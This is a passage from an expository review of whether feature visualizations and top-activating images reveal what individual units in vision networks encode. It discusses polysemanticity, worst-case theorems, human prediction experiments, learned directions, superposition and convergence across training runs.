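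Searches that started from a blend of two photographs from different clusters usually ended in one facet or the other rather than a mixture, which suggests that the facets are separate peaks. But a facet's failure to appear is only weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to it. For example, a search that started from stuffed peppers produced a whole pepper. Nguyen and his co-authors give several possible reasons, including that the network never learned to associate stuffing with peppers and that whole peppers have a much larger basin of attraction.

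Nguyen and colleagues saw no noticeable facets in the first two layers, but Cadena and colleagues found tolerance from VGG-19's second convolutional layer onwards. The networks are different, but the methods probably also contribute to the disagreement. Averaging 15 patches with stripes at different phases leaves little more than grey, and a search that starts there can end at the single highest peak, as it did for the simulated complex cell.

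*Feature Visualization* finds facets without photographs by using a diversity term. The term penalises pictures that are alike in how strongly each pair of channels is active together, summed over all positions. Moving a pattern hardly changes these sums, so the term is poorly suited to finding tolerance to shifts and better at finding differences in texture and content.

Generating varied pictures corrected one reading of a GoogLeNet unit. An ordinary search produced two eyes and downward-curving edges, which looked like the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so fur seemed a better description. Photographs that activate the unit largely supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. For another unit, the varied pictures showed several types of ball, but the search did not separate footballs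 from golf balls or tennis balls as a person would.

For an output unit, "its feature" refers to one thing, the category it was trained to respond to. The pictures in that category have little in common visually, and a list of the unit's facets is a list of the category's members. Even so, for some of the synthetic grocery-store pictures, the network's first label was "fig" or "custard apple" and "grocery store" came second.

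Hidden units have no labels to show whether their preferred patterns belong to one feature or several. Nguyen and colleagues found a unit in the first fully connected layer whose preferred pattern seems to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. The photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so they suggested "something underwater" as a description. But they considered that the unit might detect four different features that their clusters were not pure enough to separate. They tried two methods that trace an activation back to the pixels responsible, but neither settled the question.

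### Unrelated causes

*Feature Visualization* also shows varied pictures of cats, foxes and cars for unit 55 in GoogLeNet's mixed4e layer. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe the same unit as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. They argue that this one isn't detecting some hidden similarity between cats and cars, because its pictures show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

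Olah and colleagues explain that polysemantic units make a network harder to analyse. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine individually. One common explanation for such units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units.

How common it is for a unit to respond to unrelated concepts (to be "polysemantic") depends on how we judge whether concepts are related. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes units by combinations of labels joined with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The researchers inspected 128 units in an image classifier by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. But 28 of the 88 meaningful units responded to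 things with unrelated names, which the researchers grouped together because they look similar. If they had gone by names alone, they would have counted those 28 units as polysemantic too.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports a share of about 85% when weaker activations are included as well as the strongest. That figure is also hard to interpret, because the labels for the weakest activations were often just combinations of colours, and untrained networks produced the same kind of label.

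*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that counting concepts requires judgement, since "airplane" and "airport" could be two concepts or one concept related to aviation. It counts a unit that responds to both as having one meaning. But it counts a unit that responds to doughnuts and carrots as polysemantic, although "food" would cover both.

The causes of a unit's activation may have something in common even if we have no word for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that a concept need not be one that people can name or understand. But we could always invent a word for "cat face or car front", so the possibility of a name is too weak a test of a common feature. A common feature should predict new cases. If the turtle-and-diver unit responds to underwater scenes, a coral reef should activate it, which a researcher can check. "Cat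 face or car front" predicts nothing beyond the two items on the list. If researchers find no better description, it is more accurate to say that the unit has several features than to speak of "its feature".

Recent methods try to separate the causes automatically. *DUNE* (2026) collects the places in a set of images where a unit is most active and sorts them into concepts. Its example is a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. The method relies on every concept appearing among the strongest activations. If a unit responds half as strongly to violins as to dogs, and the images contain many dogs, the method may miss violins.

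### What a list of patterns leaves out

A set of pictures is a clear improvement on one picture, but the size of the set depends on a cut-off that the researcher chooses. For the complex cell with a response of 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ, the response is at least 95% of its maximum for a third of all phases, 90% for half of them and 80% for all of them. The number of facets also depends on the researcher's choice. Nguyen and colleagues chose ten clusters in advance, so they got ten pictures for every output unit. They leave open how to find the true number.

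A list of patterns also doesn't show the rule that connects them. Six striped patches at six phases could come from a cell that responds to every phase or only to those six. Cadena and colleagues' tests with crops and averages help because they use images that were not in the original batch.

Finally, a list does not show how the patterns combine. Suppose one unit adds a cat signal and a car signal from the layer below, while another takes the larger of the two. Each signal is 1 if its object is present and 0 otherwise.

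| Image | Unit that adds | Unit that takes the larger |
|---|---|---|
| Cat only | 1 | 1 |
| Car only | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 2 | 1 |

Both units have the same list of patterns when tested on one object at a time. But the first responds twice as strongly to an image that contains both a cat and a car, so its preferred pattern would show the two together, which might look like a single strange object. A convolutional unit adds its inputs, so we should expect such blends, and the turtle and diver may be one of them. Showing the unit each object alone and then both together would reveal how it combines them.

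## Does the strongest response predict the other responses?

Even a full set of preferred patterns shows only what a unit does at the top of its activation range, which few photographs reach. To call one of these patterns the unit's feature, a researcher must assume that activation falls in an orderly way as images become less like the pattern. The maximum itself gives no evidence for this assumption.

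### Two functions with the same extremes

Suppose that the input is a single number *x* between 0 and 1 and that two units compute

*f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = ReLU(100*x* − 99).

The activation of *g* is 0 until *x* reaches 0.99 and then rises steeply to 1. Both units have an activation of 0 at *x* = 0 and their highest activation, 1, at *x* = 1.

| *x* | *f*(*x*) | *g*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
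| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the inputs are spread evenly over the interval, half of them drive *f* above half its maximum, but only one in 200 drives *g* above half of its maximum. "Detects inputs near 1" therefore describes *g* well but not *f*, which measures *x* over its whole range.

The same thing happens with a first-layer filter followed by a ReLU. Its preferred pattern at a fixed norm ρ is a rescaled copy of its weights, whatever its bias. If ρ‖*w*‖ = 1 and the bias is 0, the unit is active for every image of that norm within 90 degrees of the pattern. With a bias of −0.9, it is active only within about 26 degrees. Both units have the same preferred pattern, and similarity to it correctly ranks the images that activate them, but the pattern does not show how similar an image must be to activate each unit.

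### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turned this argument into a set of theorems. Their assumptions are generous to the pictures, because the search always finds the true maximum and minimum, and the viewer also knows both activations. For a unit *f* whose inputs are images with values between 0 and 1, the viewer receives

Φ(*f*) = (*x*ₘᵢₙ, *x*ₘₐₓ, *f*ₘᵢₙ, *f*ₘₐₓ).

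A decoder *D* is any rule that turns these four items into a predicted activation for every possible image. Its error, ‖*f* − *D*(Φ(*f*))‖∞, is the largest gap between predicted and actual activation over all images.

One decoder needs no skill. It always predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation, so its error is never more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder *D* and every unit *f*, there is another unit *f*′ with Φ(*f*′) = Φ(*f*) and

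‖*f*′ − *D*(Φ(*f*′))‖∞ ≥ (*f*′ₘₐₓ − *f*′ₘᵢₙ)/2.

The proof uses two functions like those above. *f*₁ stays at its minimum until *x* = 0.5, then rises linearly to its maximum at *x* = 1. *f*₂ rises to the same maximum by *x* = 0.5 and stays there. The viewer can receive the same four items for both functions, so the decoder must make the same prediction for both. At *x* = 0.5 the functions differ by the whole range, so any prediction is wrong by at least half the range for at least one of them. The decoder also cannot determine whether the activation at that point is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

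Both functions consist of straight pieces, so a large enough neural network can compute them exactly. Restricting the theorem to neural networks therefore doesn't help the viewer. Geirhos and colleagues analyzed several other kinds of prior knowledge.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Do the extremes determine its activation for every image? | Do they show whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
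|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| The network minimises its average error on some data | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is made of straight pieces | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
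| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

If a unit's response rises from 0 to 1 over the interval and its slope cannot exceed 1, the response must be *f*(*x*) = *x*. If the slope limit is 2, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are both possible again.

The row for weighted sums of several inputs seems to contradict the first-layer result, in which the preferred pattern reveals the weights. The difference comes from the constraint on the image. Geirhos and colleagues let every pixel vary between 0 and 1, so the best image shows only the signs of the weights. Two units with two-pixel inputs make this concrete:

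*a*(*x*) = 0.01 + 0.99*x*₁ − 0.01*x*₂

*b*(*x*) = 0.99 + 0.01*x*₁ − 0.99*x*₂

Units *a* and *b* both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but for the image (1, 1), *a* gives 0.99 and *b* gives 0.01. If images instead have a fixed norm ρ and can include negative pixel values, the best image is proportional to the weights and the gap between the highest and lowest activation is 2ρ‖*w*‖, so the extremes determine the unit completely. Geirhos and colleagues make the similar point that regularisers could make weighted sums predictable from their pictures. No such constraint makes a deep unit predictable in this way, because its effective weights change with the image.

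### From the worst case to a trained unit

These theorems are worst-case results. For every unit there is another possible unit with the same extremes that the viewer would get wrong, but the proof doesn't show how often training produces one or the other. If training nearly always produced units like *f*(*x*) = *x*, a viewer who guessed a straight climb would nearly always be right, and the theorems would still hold. The measure of error is also strict, because one badly predicted image is enough to count as a failure. Someone who predicts *f*(*x*) = *x* when the unit is *f*₁ is wrong by 0.5 at the midpoint but by only 0.25 on average.

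Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily learn, but they leave open how likely that is. Answering that would take a theory of which functions training produces from realistic data, and nobody has one.

The theorems show that a unit's picture alone cannot justify predictions about its other activations. When a viewer predicts them successfully, the success depends partly on some regularity in how trained units behave, and someone has to measure whether that regularity holds for the unit in question.

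Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people find more linear units easier to interpret, as the theory suggests. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1, they started searches from photographs and measured how sharply each search changed direction in its first steps. Units with straighter paths tended to have higher scores in an earlier experiment on human prediction (the rank correlation between turning angle and score was −0.36). The distance of the whole path from a straight line showed no relationship with the scores (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

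### Does the network process the pictures like photographs?

A picture can help predict a unit's responses to photographs only if it activates the unit for reasons similar to those for which photographs do. It may not, because the search for the picture pushes activation beyond anything photographs produce. Bladon and Bent warn that inferring what a brain region "really encodes" from such extremes risks mistaking quirks of the model for preferences of the region.

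Geirhos and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet's output units, because each unit has a known category. They chose ten ImageNet categories at random and made ten pictures for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They then compared each layer's activations for a picture and a photograph using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order their entries.

The raw correlations are hard to interpret, because any two images have something in common. They therefore rescaled each layer's result:

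(*s*ₚᵢ꜀ − *s*_different) / (*s*_same − *s*_different).

Here *s*ₚᵢ꜀ is the similarity between pictures and photographs of the same category, *s*_same is the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and *s*_different is the similarity between photographs of different categories. For example, values of 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20 would give a score of 0.1. A score of 1 means that the network processes the picture as it would another photograph of the category, and a score of 0 means that the picture is no closer to the category's photographs than a photograph from a different category is.

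The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. A picture made for a cat unit therefore activates that unit strongly, but in most of the network it is no more similar to cat photographs than a photograph of a pizza is.

Ordinary unfamiliarity with the pictures is not enough to explain the gap. Geirhos and colleagues also compared photographs from two other collections, one with new photographs of the ImageNet categories and one with objects outside those categories. Photographs of the same kind still resembled each other much more than the pictures resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. However, the pictures may be much stranger to the network than either collection.

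The comparison could exaggerate the gap because it treats every position in a layer separately, giving up to 802,816 values. A picture with cat faces scattered across it could therefore score low even if the right channels responded. Photographs of the same category are less affected because their main object is usually near the centre. Averaging each channel over its grid before the comparison would show how much of the gap comes from placement. The test also covers only one network and only its output units.

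Passing the test would not be enough to identify a unit's feature either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the unit does not respond to the cow. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its pictures no longer match its behaviour on photographs.

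*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) guides the search with statistics of the features that real images produce, to make the pictures more like photographs. The resulting picture is meant to be a typical image for the unit instead of the one that activates it most.

### The butterfly unit

Measuring a unit's response to every photograph in a large set shows how much its strongest responses leave out. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, did this for AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. One unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer looks like a Monarch butterfly detector, since 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most show Monarchs.

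But the set contains 1,241 Monarch photographs, so those 59 are only 5% of them. The others produced activations ranging down to 0, with 72 at exactly 0. A lower threshold would include more Monarchs but also many more other images. Even at the threshold that best separated Monarchs from the rest, nearly all the photographs above it showed something else, partly because only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch.

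The unit was silent for more than four fifths of all photographs, but for only 6% of those showing Monarch butterflies. Gale and colleagues conclude that it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other categories. This fits the data better than "Monarch detector", but the 60 photographs that activated the unit most would not have suggested it. The unit is in a fully connected layer, so unlike a convolutional unit it has no copies at other positions. But the problem also affects convolutional units, since Gale and colleagues found none in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that reliably detected a category.

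Volunteers also looked at panels of 100 pictures, each panel made for one AlexNet unit with an image generator. Five or six of them judged whether the pictures in each panel had an object, animal or place in common.

| Layer | Units for which at least 80% of viewers saw a common object | Share of those units whose label matched the most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 4.3% | 34% |
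| First fully connected layer | 3.1% | 23% |
| Output layer | 59.3% | 95% |

The figures for hidden layers are low partly because viewers were told to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit with a clear texture preference would count as a failure. The last column avoids this problem because it covers only units whose pictures seemed to show an object. Even for these units, the object was usually not the one in the photograph that activated the unit most.

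### Can people predict a unit's activation?

Another way to judge the pictures is to see whether they help people make correct predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as the share of predictions that people get right with it minus the share they get right without it.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on hidden layers. They showed people nine synthetic pictures that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and nine that activated it as little as possible. The participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more, and were right 82% of the time (chance was 50%). When they saw photographs from the two ends of the channel's activation range instead of synthetic pictures, they were right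 92% of the time and answered faster. When they saw only one strongly activating image, they were right 65% of the time if it was synthetic and 73% if it was a photograph. Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference.

The task was easy by design because one new photograph came from the very top of the channel's range and the other from the very bottom. People could also succeed by recognising what the channel does *not* respond to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, checked this by replacing the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. If people had relied only on the strongly activating examples, accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The usual scores therefore overstate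 how well people understand what activates a unit, and by a different amount for each network.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants saw either nine reference images or none, then chose the copy with the higher activation. The task tests the claim in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation isolates the causes of an activation. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eye and not its whole face should be able to tell which square lowers the activation more.

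| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures | 68% (67% in the paper's detailed results) |
| Most activating photographs | 67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important part | 66% |
| None | 60% |

By the definition above, the pictures are worth 7 or 8 percentage points, about the same as the photographs. Much of the remaining success is possible without knowing anything about the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered is right 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy whose covered area has less contrast. The task may understate the pictures' value, since a large square often covers several possible causes at once. But the two researchers who designed the task also did no better with pictures (69%) than with photographs (73%).

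These experiments used photographs that activate the unit very strongly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, also tested photographs that activate it less strongly, so their work is the most direct test of whether the strongest response predicts the others. They first repeated the choice between two photographs for nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses. People did better with photographs than with synthetic pictures for every network. Then, for two of the networks, the researchers took the test photographs from slightly inside the activation range instead of its ends, starting with the 99th percentile. A photograph at that percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do.

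When the test images were strong rather than extreme activators, accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic pictures as examples. It also fell sharply with the strongest photographs as examples, and kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top that might have made the test unfair by reflecting a different feature. The pictures therefore helped people recognise extreme cases but helped very little with images that were merely strong.

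The result depends partly on the method and the network. The same study found that pictures were considerably more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes than for an ordinary one. This fits the theory, because networks that resist small changes tend to have gentler slopes, and knowing that the slope stays below a low enough limit is one of the few things that make prediction possible.

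In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tested MACO, their search with fixed wave strengths, on 174 people, using the covered-photograph task and output units from three networks. Participants did significantly better with MACO pictures than with pictures made by the 2017 method. Their results with the 2017 pictures did not differ significantly from their results with no pictures. In a separate test on another network, removing MACO's random crops and added noise more than doubled the activation but made the pictures less like photographs. The pictures that helped people therefore probably produced activations far below the maximum.

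In the newest study, Colin and colleagues asked people to click where a feature would appear in a new photograph, or to describe the feature in words, instead of giving them a two-choice task. They tested directions in six vision transformers, not single units, so the results apply to convolutional units only by analogy. The typical score for clicking was between 71 and 86, on a scale where 50 is chance. Participants saw a MACO picture together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active, so the study does not show how much the picture itself helped. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since people were most confident about their descriptions for DINOv2, the network for which they clicked least accurately.

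### Pictures as hypotheses

Defenders of the method can reply that nobody should have expected a picture to do this alone. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and his co-authors wrote that the method by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they presented it as a building block to combine with other tools. On this view, a picture suggests a hypothesis, such as "this unit responds to orange and black wings", which researchers then confirm or correct using photographs. Geirhos and colleagues are much more critical of the method, but they also advise using the pictures to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside examples from the dataset.

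The defence is reasonable and fits how careful researchers work. A hypothesis can be useful even if it comes from an unrepresentative image, and a person who spends an hour testing one unit may learn things that a participant who answers in seven seconds would miss. But the defence gives up the stronger claim that a picture identifies a unit's feature, because a hypothesis must pass a test before it can do that.

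The choice of test photographs also matters. Most tools for inspecting units display the photographs that activate a unit most, which come from the same end of its activation range as the picture. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and behave very differently near those points. In the covered-photograph experiment, people who saw pictures and top photographs together did no better than people who saw only one kind. For the butterfly unit, the picture and the top photographs would both have supported the Monarch hypothesis, but neither would have revealed the 72 Monarchs that did not activate the unit. Only a test that covers the unit's whole activation range could have found them.

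## Is a single unit the right thing to assign a feature to?

Every test so far starts from one unit or channel and looks for its feature. But units in the next layer usually take weighted sums of many units, so a feature could belong to a combination of units instead. Researchers call such a combination a direction. If the units at one position of a layer's grid have the activations *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, the reading along a direction *v* is

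*v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*a*ₙ.

A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others. Any other direction also has a preferred pattern, and we can search for it in the same way.

### Units and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues asked whether single units are more meaningful than other directions in a layer's activation space. They found the photographs that most activated single units in a high layer of AlexNet, then did the same for random directions. The photographs for one unit showed white flowers, and those for one random direction showed white dogs. In a network trained on handwritten digits, random directions seemed to respond to features such as a loop at the lower left or a round stroke at the top. They concluded that units are no better than random directions for studying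 what a layer represents.

The evidence for treating units as arbitrary is thin. The experiment relied on judging by eye whether the images in each group belonged together, and the paper doesn't report how often units and directions passed this test. The experiment also covered only the strongest responses. High layers give similar activations to similar photographs, so the photographs with the highest activations along almost any direction will tend to look alike, whether or not the network uses that direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence against inferring a unit's feature from similar-looking top photographs than for treating units as arbitrary.

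The way ReLU works also gives a mathematical reason to expect units to matter. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, consider a network without non-linear functions. Rotating a layer's activations replaces each unit with a mixture of units but preserves the distances between activation patterns. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the choice of units is arbitrary. ReLU prevents this because it acts on each unit separately. For example, two units with weighted sums of 1 and −1 output 1 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the sums become 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

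Brown and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network that correctly classified 92% of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They rotated a layer at random, froze it and retrained the later layers, then did the same for each later layer in turn. Retraining did not restore the accuracy, and the error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random weights.

Later work also found that units track meaningful properties better than random directions do, although the direct test was on language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, to the single unit that tracked each one best, and measured the correlation on new examples. When they randomly rotated the activations of their 12 models,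 the average correlation fell for all five kinds of property.

de Varda and colleagues also matched the models' units to each other. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. This drop was small but appeared in all 12 comparisons, so the units are not arbitrary. They are not ideal either, since a rotation chosen to give the best match did better. The paper cites a similar result for vision networks, where the original units match those of other networks better than randomly rotated units do. That result measures agreement between networks, not whether people can interpret the units.

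### Three features in two units

Superposition, the common explanation for polysemantic units mentioned earlier, is possible because the directions of different features can overlap. Suppose that an image contains features A, B and C with strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, which are never negative, and that two units compute

unit 1 = *a* + 0.8*c* and unit 2 = *b* + 0.8*c*.

Three units in the next layer can each estimate one feature, using ReLU(unit 1 − unit 2) for A, ReLU(unit 2 − unit 1) for B, and ReLU(unit 1 + unit 2 − 1) for C.

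| Features in the image, each with strength 1 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next layer responds correctly to each feature when it appears alone, but it responds to A and B together as if they were a strong C. This arrangement works only if A and B rarely appear together. If each appears independently in 10% of images, both appear in 1%.

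Suppose that the three features are orthogonal pixel patterns and that the image has a norm of 1, so *a*² + *b*² + *c*² = 1. Unit 1 then has its highest activation, 1.28, when *a* = 0.78 and *c* = 0.62, so its preferred pattern is A mixed with a slightly fainter C. Unit 2's preferred pattern is B mixed with a slightly fainter C. Neither pattern shows C alone, although the next layer uses C. The photographs that activate each unit most can also mislead. If each photograph contains one feature at full strength, those with A activate unit 1 most and those with B activate unit 2 most. A researcher who looked only at the top few would conclude that the layer detects A and B, and would miss C completely.

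Looking at directions helps, but even a well-chosen direction can have a misleading preferred pattern. Unit 1 minus unit 2 equals *a* − *b*, so its preferred pattern is A alone. Unit 1 plus unit 2 equals *a* + *b* + 1.6*c*, which responds more to C than to A or B. But its preferred pattern contains C at a strength of 0.75 and both A and B at 0.47, because the search includes everything that raises the reading.

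### Learned directions in convolutional networks

Nobody knows a real network's features in advance, so researchers have to infer useful directions from its activations. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, did this for an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged each of the layer's 256 channels over the grid, clustered similar activation patterns, and used each cluster as a direction.

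To score a direction, they took the five images with the highest readings along it and used another image network to measure how similar those images looked. They checked this measure against human judgements from Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 experiments. For early layers, agreement reached 0.71, where 0.5 is chance, but it was lower for deeper layers, so they studied only an early one.

The learned directions scored higher than single channels with 128, 256 and 512 clusters. They also did better in an automated version of the task in which people choose between two images, even when the images came from the middle of the activation range. Klindt and colleagues then added the activations of every pair of channels. Most sums scored lower than the better channel of the pair, but a good fraction scored higher. Channels that already had high scores gained the least.

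The clustering method has a built-in advantage on this score, because it groups images with similar activations and the score is higher for similar-looking images. The directions also scored higher than channels in untrained networks, so part of the difference exists before the network has learned any features.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared channels and directions by testing people. The revised version of March 2026 reports three experiments with 481 participants in total. The researchers selected 80 channels from each network. For each channel, they used the 300 photographs that activated it most to learn a dictionary of ten directions for the layer. The dictionary describes each activation pattern as a weighted sum of its directions, with no negative weights. They paired each channel with the direction that was most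 often strongest across its photographs.

Each participant completed 40 trials of the two-photograph choice that Borowski and colleagues introduced, either for channels or for directions, with photographs as the examples. If all the strongly activating photographs show fish and the weakly activating ones show other things, people can choose the new photograph of a fish without knowing what activates the channel. In the second and third experiments, the researchers therefore took the weakly activating photographs from the same categories as the strongly activating ones or from related categories.

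| Experiment | Network | Correct answers for single channels | Correct answers for learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard task | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Matched categories | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Matched categories | VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Participants did better with directions than with channels in all three experiments, and in ResNet-50 the gap grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points when the categories matched. In both networks, accuracy for directions rose with the depth of the layer, while accuracy for channels showed no reliable trend. Colin and colleagues also estimated how much each channel and direction affected the network's classifications, and found that directions mattered at least as much as channels.

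These results support learned directions as the better starting point for interpretation, especially in deep layers. Channels are still interpretable to some degree, since people were right about them more than three quarters of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The strong examples were again photographs from the top of the activation range, so the experiments provide little evidence about moderate activations. The directions also depend on the method, because a dictionary of twenty directions would divide the same activations differently from a dictionary of ten.

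### Training the network again

If the task determined which features units have, training again from different random weights should produce the same units in a different order. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Convergent Learning* by training four networks based on AlexNet from different random weights. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of test photographs correctly. The researchers recorded each channel's activations at every position for every photograph in ImageNet's validation set, then correlated each channel of one network with every channel in the same layer of another.

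| Layer | Channels with no match above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 17% |
| Convolution 2 | 37% |
| Convolution 3 | 63% |
| Convolution 4 | 92% |
| Convolution 5 | 75% |

In the first layer, the best-matched channels had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations near 0.3. But in the fourth layer, about nine in ten channels had no close counterpart in the other network. Mutual information, which also captures non-linear relationships, gave similar results.

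Li and colleagues then tried to predict each channel in one network from a weighted sum of as few channels as possible in the other. On average, 4.7 channels were enough in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of channels may therefore represent the same thing in both networks, with one using, for example, six channels for faces and the other five. The predictions were poor from the third layer on, and the researchers could not explain why.

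Superposition is one explanation, because two networks can represent the same features but mix them differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate the effect for uncorrelated features. If a unit in one network represents a single feature and a unit in another mixes *n* features equally, including that one, their correlation is 1/√*n*. The correlation is 0.58 with three features and 0.5 with four, and 0.5 would not count as a match in the table above.

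The two units from the superposition example show how such a comparison can mislead. Suppose that a second training run learns the same three features but gives the shared direction to B instead of C:

unit 1 = *a* + 0.8*b* and unit 2 = *c* + 0.8*b*.

If the features are independent and vary equally, the two versions of unit 1 have a correlation of 0.61, and the two versions of unit 2 have a correlation of 0.98. Unit 2 would count as an almost perfect match, but the photographs that activate it most show B in the first training run and C in the second. So a researcher might give different labels to two highly correlated units.

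Longon and colleagues tested whether different mixtures hide shared features by training small networks to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 units. They trained two networks of each size from different random starts, and the two mixed their shared features differently. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. The autoencoder learns many directions and describes each activation pattern with only a few of them. Matching these directions instead of units sharply increased the agreement between the networks with 16 and 32 units. It reduced agreement between the networks with 8 units, perhaps because they had few features in common.

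In a deep layer of ResNet-50, the directions matched better between two training runs than units did, but in a middle layer they matched worse. Nobody knows the network's true features, so the improvement in the deep layer could also be an artifact of the autoencoder.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu et al., 2018) compared groups of units, counting two groups as a match if each unit in either group is approximately a weighted sum of the units in the other. Even by this measure, almost all convolutional layers showed very low similarity between training runs. This rules out the simplest explanation, that each run learns the same combinations and only divides them among the units differently. But the networks could still share features. In the superposition example, both runs represent A, B and C, yet no weighted sum of the first run's units gives *a* + 0.8*b*.

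Other studies disagree about whether single units match across networks. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, found that individual units' response profiles are preserved across networks above chance, even in deep layers. Brown and colleagues found that two trained networks generally matched less well than two untrained ones. Both findings can hold if they use different baselines, since trained units can match better than random directions but worse than untrained units. Untrained units may match well because they respond mainly to simple properties such as brightness. Some units do seem to recur widely. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a 2025 survey, describes "Rosetta neurons" that researchers found across different vision architectures, training methods and tasks.

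### What makes training runs agree?

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved that two networks must have matching units under certain conditions, including that an exact linear formula converts one network's activations into the other's, both at a layer and at the next one. A ReLU unit switches on at a particular boundary, where the next layer's response changes slope. A linear formula cannot remove a change of slope, so every unit whose switching affects the next layer must have a counterpart in the other network with the same boundary. The two units' weighted sums are then equal up to a scaling factor.

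The proof also gives a minimum for the share of units in a layer that must match:

share ≥ *m*/*d*.

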